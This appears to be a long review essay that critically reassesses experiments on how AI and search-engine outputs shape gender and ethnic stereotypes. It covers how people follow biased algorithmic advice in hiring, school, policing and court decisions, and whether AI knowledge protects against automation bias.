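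Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched for the word "person" in 37 countries and then, three months later, in 52. The images showed more men in countries with greater gender inequality. But results for a single country can be erratic. Among the 30 countries in both rounds, the first and second results had a correlation of only 0.60. Belgium's images were about 70% women, although Belgian society is unlikely to treat women as the default person.

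### What the pictures do to beliefs

To find out whether such pictures influence people, Kay and colleagues asked participants to estimate the share of women in each occupation. Two weeks later, they showed the same people a manipulated set of images and asked again. About 7% of the second estimate came from the images. Other papers, including *Representativeness and face-ism*, report this as a shift of about 7%, which is easy to misread as seven percentage points. If 7% is the weight people gave to the images, raising the share of women in them by 10 points raised the average estimate by only 0.7 points. At that weight, the 16-point gap between the share of women among real chief executives and their share in Google's pictures would lower estimates by about one point.

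Rohrbach and colleagues found a larger effect. They asked 607 people in the US and UK to estimate the share of women in the House of Representatives or the House of Commons. Participants then had to look at a page of images of politicians for at least 20 seconds, with women making up either half or about one in ten, and estimate again. Those who saw few women underestimated the share by about 11 points on average, while those who saw equal numbers of women and men were almost exactly right. In a further experiment, the researchers asked 781 Americans the question only once, after the images, in case people had changed their answers only because they were asked twice. They still found a difference of 11.5 points.

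These images were far more skewed than most real results for parliaments. The share of women differed by 40 points between the two pages, so the 11-point difference in estimates amounts to roughly 2.7 points for every 10-point difference in the images. At that rate, the shortfall for the US Senate would lower people's estimates by about 1.6 points. The rate in Kay and colleagues' experiment would give 0.4 points. Both figures assume that small skews have proportionally small effects, and neither accounts for seeing similar pictures many times.

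In the 2024 experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, 423 Americans searched Google. Participants in one group looked up images of 22 occupations, those in another looked up text about them in Google News, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. They then rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The researchers compared the strength of these associations, ignoring the sign. It was 0.06 higher after image searches than in either of the other groups, and text searches had almost no effect. The difference was larger for some occupations, such as "model", which people rated at −0.32 after searching for text and −0.62 after searching for images.

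| Experiment | Subject | Earlier belief measured? | Effect of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | Familiar occupations | Yes, two weeks before | About 0.7 points for every 10-point change in the share of women |
| Rohrbach and colleagues | Parliaments | Yes, just before, in the first of two experiments | About 11 points between pages with 10% and 50% women |
| Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) | Occupations in science, technology and the arts | No, but there was a control group | 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

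Guilbeault and colleagues call the stronger associations an amplification of gender bias, but their main measure did not assess whether the associations were accurate. If most models are women, a person who moves from −0.32 to −0.62 may have come closer to the truth. The experiment also produced suggestive evidence from an implicit association test, which compares how quickly people sort words when, for example, science and men share a key and when science and women do. People who had searched for images showed a stronger association between men and science than the control group, and still did three days later. But their difference from the text group was not significant, and psychologists disagree about how reliable the test is.

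The 2025 experiment avoids the accuracy problem because it deals with age, and the workforce has no systematic age gap between women and men. Guilbeault and colleagues found that 459 Americans who googled images of occupations came away with more biased beliefs about women's and men's ages, so the images moved them away from the truth. The same error appears in chatbot text. Nature Asia reports that in about 40,000 résumés invented by ChatGPT, women were on average 1.6 years younger than men.

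### Old beliefs or new ones

A change of belief after seeing pictures is not necessarily confirmation bias. Vlasceanu and Amodio deliberately chose four occupations that few Americans know: chandler, draper, peruker and lapidary. Their 130 participants first said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job, and most chose a man. They then saw a page of Google images showing either 90% men or equal numbers of men and women, and answered again. After the male-dominated page, 31% thought a woman was more likely, compared with 58% after the balanced one. People who had seen balanced pages were also more likely to pick a woman when choosing between two applicants.

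This looks mostly like learning. Someone who has never heard of a peruker (a wigmaker) and sees a page of pictures of them has more evidence than before, and nobody told participants that the researchers had chosen the proportions of women and men. If participants made a mistake, it was treating the page as a fair sample. A search engine selects pictures for reasons other than representativeness, just as a sycophantic chatbot selects examples that suit the user.

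The male-dominated page did not significantly change people's answers, and Vlasceanu and Amodio interpret this as the images reinforcing an existing belief. But the experiment lacked a group that saw no images, so unchanged answers could equally mean that the images had no effect. A question with only two possible answers also can't detect reinforcement, because someone who goes from 60% to 95% sure that perukers are men will answer "a man" both times. Weight of advice also can't detect a rise in confidence when the answer stays the same.

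In a second experiment, with 137 people, the male-dominated page did make answers more male, but a page with 70% women changed them about three times as much in the other direction. If people mainly dismissed evidence against their expectations, the male-dominated page should have had the larger effect. Part of the difference is probably because most participants had already answered "a man" and could not move further in that direction. Still, people did not ignore pictures that contradicted their first guess.

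The other experiments, by Kay and colleagues and by Rohrbach and colleagues, support the same conclusion. Participants started with fairly accurate estimates and moved towards whatever they saw. This shows that pictures can teach people something false, which is worrying for a different reason, because carefully checking one's own prejudices would not help much. A user would need to ask how the search engine had chosen the pictures, or look up the actual figure.

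The closest evidence of confirmation bias comes from a study by Otterbacher and colleagues. According to Krieg and colleagues, it found that people with sexist attitudes were less likely to notice and report gender bias in image results. This fits the idea that people scrutinize output less when it matches their beliefs. However, those participants may have noticed the imbalance and thought it was accurate. In that case, they disagreed about what counts as bias and had not necessarily looked less carefully.

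### Machine-written replies to stereotypes

If one algorithm can spread a stereotype, another might weaken it by replying to it. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,247 Americans, who read ten short exchanges in the style of social media posts. The control group read only exchanges about neutral topics such as hiking. In the other three groups, five of the exchanges began with a stereotype, for example that women are bad at science. One of these groups saw a bland reply to each stereotype. The other two saw replies ChatGPT had written to counter it, either with facts or by saying that anyone can have the trait, whatever their gender.

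Participants rated the counter-statements 63 or 64 out of 100 for effectiveness. But neither kind had a significant overall effect on an implicit association test about women, men, careers and family, or on how strongly people said they agreed with stereotypes. How convincing a reply seems is evidently a poor guide to whether it changes people. However, five short replies are not many, and the association test measures how quickly people connect ideas, which may have little to do with what they believe.

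The subgroup results look more dramatic. Compared with the control group, people over 35 who read the factual replies had a weaker association between women and family, while younger women who read them had a stronger one. Kiritchenko and colleagues take this as a sign that replies should be tailored to their audience, but the evidence is weak. The result for younger women had a p-value of 0.09, which most researchers would not call significant. Two kinds of reply and eight overlapping groups by age and gender also allowed 16 comparisons with the control group, and at the 10% level one or two would look significant by chance alone. To test the age difference, researchers would have to predict it before running a new experiment.

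People who agreed more with stereotypes enjoyed the counter-statements less and thought them less effective. The correlations were weak (−0.25 and −0.28). As with the death penalty studies, low ratings don't prove that the counter-statements failed with the people who most needed them.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to measure prior beliefs about gender. When Kiritchenko and colleagues asked directly, average agreement with five stereotypes was only 17 out of 100. They then used a method that hides individual answers. Half of the participants saw four harmless statements, the other half saw the same four plus a stereotype, and everyone reported only how many they agreed with. The difference between the two averages estimates the share who accept the stereotype. By this method, about 11% thought that men are better leaders than women, and about 42% that women are better caretakers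 than men. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty, since hardly any of their students admitted to a gender bias about careers. Researchers who ask people outright what they believe may therefore misclassify many statements as congruent or incongruent.

The researchers picked replies that other people had judged plausible but did not check whether the facts in them were true. One reply answered the claim that women are bad at science by saying that women earn about half of all science and engineering degrees. Even if the figure is right, it measures how many women study science, which is only indirect evidence of how good they are at it. A reader who already rejects the stereotype has little reason to notice the difference.

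## Acting on advice that fits a stereotype

The students in Wang and colleagues' experiment turned down majors only for themselves. School boards, police officers and recruiters decide about other people, often after seeing a score or recommendation, and someone else loses out if they rely on a stereotype. If people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype (selective adherence), their decisions could be unfair even if the advice were fair. Later studies often cite one set of Dutch experiments as evidence that people do this.

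### A low score against a good evaluation

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked people to act as board members of a hypothetical Dutch high school. The school had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. The first two experiments used ordinary citizens, who were realistic participants because Dutch school boards include volunteers such as parents. The third used civil servants.

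For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, others read that consultants had, and both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The three teachers scored 8, 6 and 4. The teacher who scored 4 never had the worst evaluation, and in some versions she had the best. To follow the score, a participant had to let her go and keep a colleague with a poor evaluation. The scenario was inspired by the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithmic score despite a good record.

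Few participants followed the score when choosing which teacher to let go. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, 11.5% followed it when it came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. In the second, with 904 participants, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Roughly eight in ten instead let go of the teacher with the worst evaluation. This is good evidence against a large automation bias in this task, because participants followed the algorithm about as often as the consultants. The two experiments together could reliably detect a difference of about 5 percentage points, so a smaller difference might still exist.

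It is harder to say whether participants were right to ignore the score. They were told it was 95% accurate but had no such figure for the personnel officer. Someone who believed the 95% figure might reasonably have followed the score more often than they did.

### Changing a surname

The second experiment also tested selective adherence. In half the cases, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname, and in the other half her surname was El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. For this test, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc kept only the 792 participants of Dutch descent, whom they assumed to be more likely to hold negative stereotypes about migrants. The third experiment repeated the test with 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent.

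| Participants and source of the score | Followed the low score of a teacher with a Dutch surname | Followed the low score of a teacher called El Amrani |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Citizens, both sources | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Civil servants, both sources | 8.3% | 5.0% |

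The evidence for selective adherence is in the third row. There, 47 of 383 people followed the low score and let El Amrani go, while 35 of 409 did the same with the teacher who had a Dutch surname. The odds of following the low score were therefore 50% higher for El Amrani (an odds ratio of 1.50), and the probability was 43% higher. At the rate for the Dutch surname, about 33 people would have let El Amrani go, so the finding depends on roughly 14 extra decisions.

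The p-value is 0.042 with a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and 0.083 with the more usual two-sided test. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.95 to 2.40, which includes 1, the value for no effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc registered their prediction in advance, so a one-sided test is legitimate. But they would have needed about 1,070 people per surname to reliably detect a true gap of this size with a two-sided test, and they had about 400 per surname.

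Most of the gap came from people who thought that human experts had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the gap was only one percentage point, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −5 to 7 points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether people follow an algorithm selectively. It also doesn't show that they treat algorithmic and human advice differently, since the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.147).

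Even with a much larger sample, the study could not have separated selective adherence from plain discrimination, because El Amrani always had the lowest score. Participants who were more willing to let go of a teacher with a Moroccan surname would have produced the same result, whatever they thought of the score. To tell the two apart, some participants would have to see El Amrani with a score of 6 or 8, or with no score.

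### The childcare benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the third experiment in February 2021, just after a scandal that closely resembled their scenario. The Dutch tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as high-risk, and nationality was one of its criteria. Officials then checked the flagged claims by hand. The authorities wrongly accused families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt or broke up. A parliamentary report called *Unprecedented Injustice* appeared in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

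According to the Dutch data protection authority, both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the scandal to illustrate selective adherence, but it could equally illustrate ordinary deference to the algorithm. If officials had accepted every flag, migrant families would still have suffered most, because the algorithm took nationality into account. Evidence of selective adherence would have to include how officials treated flagged families with only Dutch nationality.

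The civil servants in the third experiment were significantly less likely to follow a low score for El Amrani than for a teacher with a Dutch surname (two-sided p = 0.020). A rough comparison of the two experiments gives z ≈ 2.8, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The civil servants also followed the algorithm less often than they followed the human experts (4.8% versus 8.6%).

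Alon-Barkat and Busuioc prefer the scandal as an explanation. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of algorithms in government. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the algorithm did not do significantly worse than the experts (6.9% and 8.8%). This supports the idea that the scandal reduced trust in algorithms, but reduced trust doesn't explain the surname result, which also reversed when the score came from human experts. To explain that result, the scandal would also need to have made participants more careful about ethnic discrimination in general. Participants might also have wanted to look fair, especially since a panel with links to the government had invited them. Professional training is another possible explanation, although Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a lot of research in which trained officials do discriminate.

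Selective adherence is a reasonable hypothesis about how people use advice, but these experiments give it little support, and they give almost none to the claim that people follow algorithms this way. The reversal is also a reason to be cautious about treating a stereotype as a fixed prior belief. The scandal may have changed how willing civil servants were to act on their beliefs about Moroccan-Dutch teachers, even if it did not change those beliefs.

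### Risk scores for defendants

Research on American courts fits the idea better. In 2019, Green and Chen asked members of the public to read details of arrests and predict whether the defendants would reoffend, with or without an algorithm's risk score. As Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe the results, participants relied more on the score when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one. Unlike the teacher experiments, this study had a group without a score, which shows what people would have predicted anyway.

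Judges in Kentucky behaved similarly. In a 2018 study, Stevenson compared pre-trial detention decisions before and after a 2011 reform that made risk scores mandatory. Judges were more likely to accept low scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for Black ones. These decisions had real consequences, but judges know more about a case than its score, so some of the overrides may reflect other differences between defendants. The scores also had less lasting influence than their supporters had hoped, because judges released more people right after the reform but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years.

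Neither study compared the algorithm with a human adviser, so people might use a probation officer's opinion in the same selective way. People can also only be selective about risk scores if they use them, and not every experiment found that they do. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found in 2019 that participants did not significantly change their predictions in response to an algorithm, even when they received feedback about its high accuracy or could earn money for correct answers.

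### Police officers and escape routes

Professionals may also compare advice with their experience instead of a stereotype. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen studied this in *‘Just like I thought’* with 124 Dutch police officers, who responded to a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers had to choose between two locations to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of them.

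The researchers interviewed other officers to decide which location fitted professional judgement. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the robbers to escape by motorway in a fast car, so the location near the motorway counted as congruent. About half of the recommendations came with a short explanation, such as that robbers often flee by motorway.

| | No explanation | With an explanation |
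|---|---|---|
| Trust in congruent advice (1–7) | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Trust in incongruent advice (1–7) | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the congruent advice significantly more, while explanations made no significant difference. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust and follow AI advice that confirms what they already thought. The claim about trust is well supported, but the paper goes too far when it also says that officers "only trust" such advice, since trust in incongruent advice was still well above the midpoint of 4.

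The evidence on whether congruence made officers more likely to follow advice is more indirect. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it, with each extra point of trust adding 0.243 to the log-odds. In the main analysis, trust was 0.377 points higher for congruent than for incongruent advice. Together, these figures imply that the difference in trust would lead an officer who otherwise followed half of the recommendations to follow about 52% if they were congruent. Congruence probably affected decisions in other ways too, most obviously because officers would often have gone to the congruent location without any advice. One group of officers received no recommendation and would have been the right baseline for judging how much the AI changed decisions, but Selten and colleagues left it out of the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses.

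Like the clinicians, the officers may have had good reason to distrust advice that conflicted with their experience. The scenarios had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether their distrust was justified.

### Choosing job candidates with a biased AI

Hiring experiments are the most direct challenge to the idea that people resist advice that clashes with a stereotype. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 Americans screened résumés for 16 occupations, half of them high-status, such as construction manager, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés, all from men, and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's experimental group. The researchers matched these four for quality and signaled race through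 names and memberships of student and cultural associations. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check.

Each participant first chose without advice, then saw recommendations from a neutral AI, a moderately biased one and a severely biased one. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one side and neither from the other. The moderate bias either matched the average preferences of three real language models or reversed them.

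Without advice, participants showed no significant preference for white or non-white candidates. With advice, they mostly followed it. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant picked more candidates from the group the AI favoured. Advice fits the stereotype if it favoured white candidates for high-status jobs or non-white candidates for low-status ones.

| Job and favoured candidates | Fits the stereotype? | Severely biased AI | Moderately biased AI |
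|---|---|---|---|
| High-status, white | Yes | 90% | 75% |
| High-status, non-white | No | 91% | 75% |
| Low-status, non-white | Yes | 86% | 77% |
| Low-status, white | No | 85% | 70% |

Participants did not follow the severely biased AI noticeably more when its bias fitted the stereotype. The only sizeable gap in the table is for moderate bias in low-status jobs, where they followed the advice 77% of the time if it fitted and 70% if it didn't. This comparison needs some care because the paper labels moderate advice differently. The real models favoured white candidates for both kinds of job, and the paper calls this "congruent" for both.

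The seven-point gap is also weak evidence of selective adherence. For low-status jobs, participants favoured non-white candidates 59% of the time before they saw any advice. From that starting point, advice for non-white candidates moved choices by 19 points and advice for white candidates moved them by 29, so the advice that clashed with the stereotype had more influence. The starting point is uncertain, however, because the figure was 46% with the neutral AI.

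Wilson and colleagues also measured participants' beliefs, using an implicit association test on race and social status and asking them directly how competent they thought each group was. On average, participants associated white people with higher status than each of the other groups, so the AI's recommendations could confirm a stereotype. But neither measure helped to predict whom participants picked, contrary to what selective adherence predicts. That analysis was exploratory, though, and a participant's general view of a group may be a poor guide to how they read four particular résumés.

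This pattern was stronger among participants who said the recommendations had not been important to them. They changed their choices by only 4 percentage points when severe bias fitted the stereotype, but by 49 points when the bias went against it. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a familiar bias is easier to spot, citing Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's finding that people rely less on AI recommendations once they notice bias. If so, a recruiter who looks out for the usual stereotypes could miss a bias in the other direction. But participants rated the advice only after they had finished choosing, so some may have called it unimportant because they had not followed it.

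The 90% figure comes from a task that made the advice very easy to follow. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, and participants had to choose three of them. Following the severely biased AI meant choosing both of the candidates it recommended and one of the others. Someone with no strong view could use the advice as a tie-breaker without turning down a better candidate, so the experiment doesn't show that participants would have chosen a weaker candidate because the AI recommended him. Using the advice this way still does harm when it is repeated, because small pushes in the same direction will shut out many equally qualified people.

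### What professionals preferred before the advice

Wilson and colleagues' participants were not professional recruiters, and their choices had no consequences. A study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre was more realistic in both respects. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems to limit risks to fundamental rights. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether this oversight prevents discrimination. The participants were 1,411 professionals in personnel and banking in Italy and Germany.

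The researchers first had 528 other people, who became the applicants, do two tasks. In one, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, they were lent money, tripled it by investing it, and decided how much to pay back. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and they earned more if an applicant they picked had solved more sums or paid back more money.

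A third of the professionals decided alone, a third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI was advising them and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

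Professionals followed the two systems at the same low rate. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The Centre's own accounts can therefore sound contradictory. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Centre's policy team, reported that the professionals largely ignored the advice, while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one.

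Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic AI, professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Its advice changed their choices even though they had received a clear warning about the system.

### Agreeing with advice without following it

Gaudeul and colleagues also asked the professionals beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. Most Germans preferred Germans and most Italians preferred Italians, while the professionals as a whole were almost evenly split on gender. These preferences affected their choices by about the same amount with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. So professionals who preferred men were not especially responsive to an AI that also favored men.

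The paper's conclusion puts this differently. It says that professionals overrode the fair AI to favour their preferred applicants, and followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched theirs. That can be true without any selective adherence. Suppose a recruiter chooses the man 60% of the time when deciding alone between similar applicants, and a recommendation adds 5 points to the chance of choosing whichever applicant it supports:

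- if the AI recommends the man, the recruiter chooses him 65% of the time, and so follows the AI in 65% of cases
- if the AI recommends the woman, the recruiter chooses her 45% of the time, and so follows the AI in 45% of cases

The recruiter follows the AI far more often when its recommendation matches the recruiter's own preference, even though the recommendation has the same influence in both cases. Researchers can detect this only if they know what people choose without advice. Gaudeul and colleagues included a group that received no advice, and its choices suggest that the effects of preferences and advice simply added together. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had no such group, and Selten and colleagues had one but did not analyse it.

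Gaudeul and colleagues describe the low rate of following advice as algorithm aversion. Most professionals did rely on the AI too little, since they would have earned significantly more by always following it, even the generic version. But the study had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show that they were averse to algorithms in particular. They may have trusted their own judgement too much, whoever was advising them.

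The payments also show that a discriminatory recommendation can be accurate. In the researchers' tests, the generic hiring model was right about 91% of the time and the fair one about 85%, though these figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate test data. A professional who followed the generic AI may have been trying to pick the best performer and did not necessarily hold a false belief about women. In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Checking the advice more closely might not have helped, since they would have found that it was usually accurate.

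### Deference or confirmation

The table lists what each study can contribute to the comparison. Advice "fitted" if it matched a stereotype or, in the studies of police officers and European professionals, the person's own judgement or preference.

| Study | Prior belief | Human adviser for comparison? | Advice that fitted | Advice that did not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, citizens | Assumed | Yes | 12.3% followed it (algorithm only: 11.6%) | 8.6% followed it (algorithm only: 10.6%) |
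| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, civil servants | Assumed | Yes | 5.0% followed it (algorithm only: 2.7%) | 8.3% followed it (algorithm only: 5.9%) |
| Green and Chen | Assumed | No | Relied on more | Relied on less |
| Selten and colleagues | Assumed from interviews with other officers | No | Average trust of 5.3 out of 7 | Average trust of 4.9 out of 7 |
| Wilson and colleagues, severe bias | Measured, but did not predict choices | No | Followed in 86–90% of cases | Followed in 85–91% of cases |
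| Gaudeul and colleagues | Measured beforehand | No | Own preferences had the same effect as with no AI | The same |

None of these studies meets all the conditions for a sound test of bias, and the pattern in the second column fits the confirmation account poorly. All the evidence that fit with a stereotype matters comes from studies that assumed what people believed, while the two that measured beliefs found that it made little or no difference. Measuring beliefs may not explain this difference, because the studies also varied in country, task and type of advice. Green and Chen's result is the hardest to dismiss, because they knew what people predicted without a score. Perhaps stereotypes about race and crime are stronger than those about race and jobs, or people feel less pressure to look fair when they judge a defendant.

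Deference explains the results better, but only in a loose sense. People often let the AI's bias influence their decisions whether or not they shared it. Wilson and colleagues' participants did so in nine out of ten cases, and the European professionals did so to a smaller extent. This influence alone is not automation bias. Only Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for that, and they found no sign of it among citizens and the opposite among civil servants.

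The biggest difference in the table is between studies, with about one in ten Dutch participants following the score, compared with about nine in ten of Wilson and colleagues' American participants. The Dutch participants had a written evaluation that pointed to a different teacher, whereas the Americans had four similar résumés and little time. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that people follow advice mainly when they have no better information, and that having such information matters more than whether the advice fits a stereotype. This is consistent with the conversations about conspiracy theories, in which people with firm beliefs changed their minds when they heard enough evidence.

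Researchers could test this by making some candidates clearly better than others and varying which ones the AI recommends. If people defer to the AI because they lack other evidence, they should follow biased advice much less often when it favours the weaker candidate. If confirming their beliefs matters more, they should still pick the weaker candidate when the advice fits a stereotype they already held.

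## Whether digital skills protect people

Digital skills should make people less dependent on biased recommendations by helping them find better information. How well these skills protect people depends on who has them, whether skilled people catch more errors, and whether they catch false claims they want to believe. Researchers have tested the last point least, even though confirmation bias should make those errors the hardest to notice.

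### Measuring skill

Researchers can ask people to rate their own skills, quiz them on facts, or give them a task and score the result. Only a task shows whether people use what they know, but a self-rating takes a few seconds and needs no answer key.

*The artificial intelligence divide* (Wang, Boerman and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 1,088 Dutch people. Participants took a quiz of four true-or-false statements about how AI selects news and entertainment, for example that websites show everyone the same content. They also rated how well they could do six things, such as turning off personalisation. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.34, so self-ratings accounted for about 12% of the variation in quiz scores.

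People's ratings of their own skills don't match their test scores partly because knowing that a website personalises its content is different from knowing where the settings are, and partly because four statements make a rough test. But one group of respondents gave themselves almost the lowest possible rating and still got 2.2 of the four statements right on average. Wang and colleagues warn that confident people may rate their skills too highly and people with low self-esteem may rate theirs too low.

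Self-ratings are probably even less reliable at measuring how well people check statements they agree with. Someone who accepts a false statement that fits their beliefs usually gets no sign of the mistake, so they have no reason to lower their rating.

### Who has the skills

In the larger Dutch survey, reported in *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context*, Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese (2021) asked 2,106 people in 2019 whether five statements about algorithms in the media were true or false. They counted all five as false. The table shows the percentage of people who called each one true.

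| Statement | Everyone | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55+ | Men | Women | Lower education | Higher education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms work without human influence | 54 | 45 | 59 | 50 | 57 | 63 | 44 |
| Algorithms are neutral and free of bias | 53 | 42 | 62 | 46 | 60 | 68 | 31 |
| Algorithms can solve every problem in society | 44 | 40 | 49 | 35 | 53 | 59 | 21 |
| Algorithms reason as critically as humans | 54 | 46 | 60 | 49 | 60 | 65 | 39 |
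| Algorithms will replace human workers in the media | 64 | 60 | 66 | 60 | 68 | 71 | 53 |

Education made the biggest difference. The belief that algorithms are free of bias was more than twice as common among people with less education. This belief matters most for whether people scrutinize algorithms, because a person who holds it has little reason to check a ranking or a score.

The totals are less reliable than the differences between groups. People had to answer true or false, so if everyone had guessed, about half would have called each statement true, which is close to the actual share for four of the five. Since every statement counted as false, people who tend to agree with survey statements would also look misinformed. The last two statements are also less clearly false than they were. Zarouali and colleagues expected that some of their misconceptions might stop being misconceptions,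 and someone who agrees today that algorithms will replace media workers is not obviously wrong.

The survey by Wang and colleagues let people answer "I do not know", and about a third did so on two of the four quiz statements. It sorted people into five groups by their knowledge, their self-rated skill and their attitude to AI:

| Group | Share of people | Quiz statements right (of 4) | Self-rated skill (1–5) | Attitude to AI (1–5) | Average age | Low education |
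|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average users | 44% | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 49 | 16% |
| Expert advocates | 25% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 42 | 9% |
| Expert sceptics | 15% | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 56 | 22% |
| Unskilled sceptics | 9% | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 62 | 42% |
| Neutral unskilled | 7% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 58 | 42% |

The two unskilled groups were older and less educated, as in the 2019 survey, and both appeared again in a second sample of 1,425 people. The name "expert sceptics" overstates that group's expertise, because its members differed from average users in disliking AI but not significantly in knowledge or self-rated skill.

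The evidence on gender is weaker. Men were more likely than women to be expert advocates, but no more or less likely to be in either unskilled group. Self-rated skill helped define the groups, so men may have been more likely to count as experts partly because they were more confident in their skills.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT. They still show that digital skills are unevenly spread, but participants in them did not have to find an error.

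### Knowing about AI and following its advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how people use AI advice. They expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, those who know a little to trust it too much, and those who know a lot to trust it about as much as it deserves.

Horowitz and Kahn tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1. Familiarity with AI and experience of using it each made up two-fifths of the score, and a two-question quiz made up the rest. Only 25 people got full marks on the quiz,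 so the score mostly measures exposure to AI.

When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the lowest background score, rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. The curve comes from this equation, where B is the background score:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289B − 1.547B²

In the equation, switching peaks at B = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547) ≈ 0.42. About three-quarters of people scored below 0.31, so for most of the sample, more background went with more switching. The unadjusted averages peaked earlier, near the average score of about 0.22. The decline above the peak is less certain. The equation gives about 19% at 0.86, the highest score in the sample, and 16% only at a score of 1, which is beyond the data. On these figures, the people with the most background in AI switched about as often as those with the least.

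The experiment is good evidence that a little familiarity with AI makes people more willing to follow it, but it is a poor test of whether digital skills protect people. The curve includes all switches, even those from a wrong answer to a right one, so an expert who ignored good and bad advice alike would look well calibrated.

### Cadets and the public

A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), does separate good advice from bad. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took part in the same experiment, with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the other group.

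Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated switching rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex. If about half of the advice was correct, as the design implies, the published counts suggest that both groups switched to correct advice in roughly one trial in ten, so the cadets did not simply ignore the AI more. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this information made almost no difference to the public.

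Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the result, but the groups differed in many other ways:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Country | United States | Nine countries |
| Women | 28% | 57% |
| Studied science, technology or engineering | 59% | 36% |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Background in AI (0–1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |

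Of the differences between the groups, the practice scores make the comparison hardest to interpret. Members of the public were barely better than chance at recognising the aircraft, so many had little reason to stand by their first answer. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but such adjustments are rarely perfect. Background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the analysis included the other factors, so this is not good evidence that knowing about AI protected the cadets.

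### Scepticism and reasoning ability

Attitudes to AI may matter more than knowledge of it. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI. Those who liked AI more missed more of its errors. The sceptics were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures.

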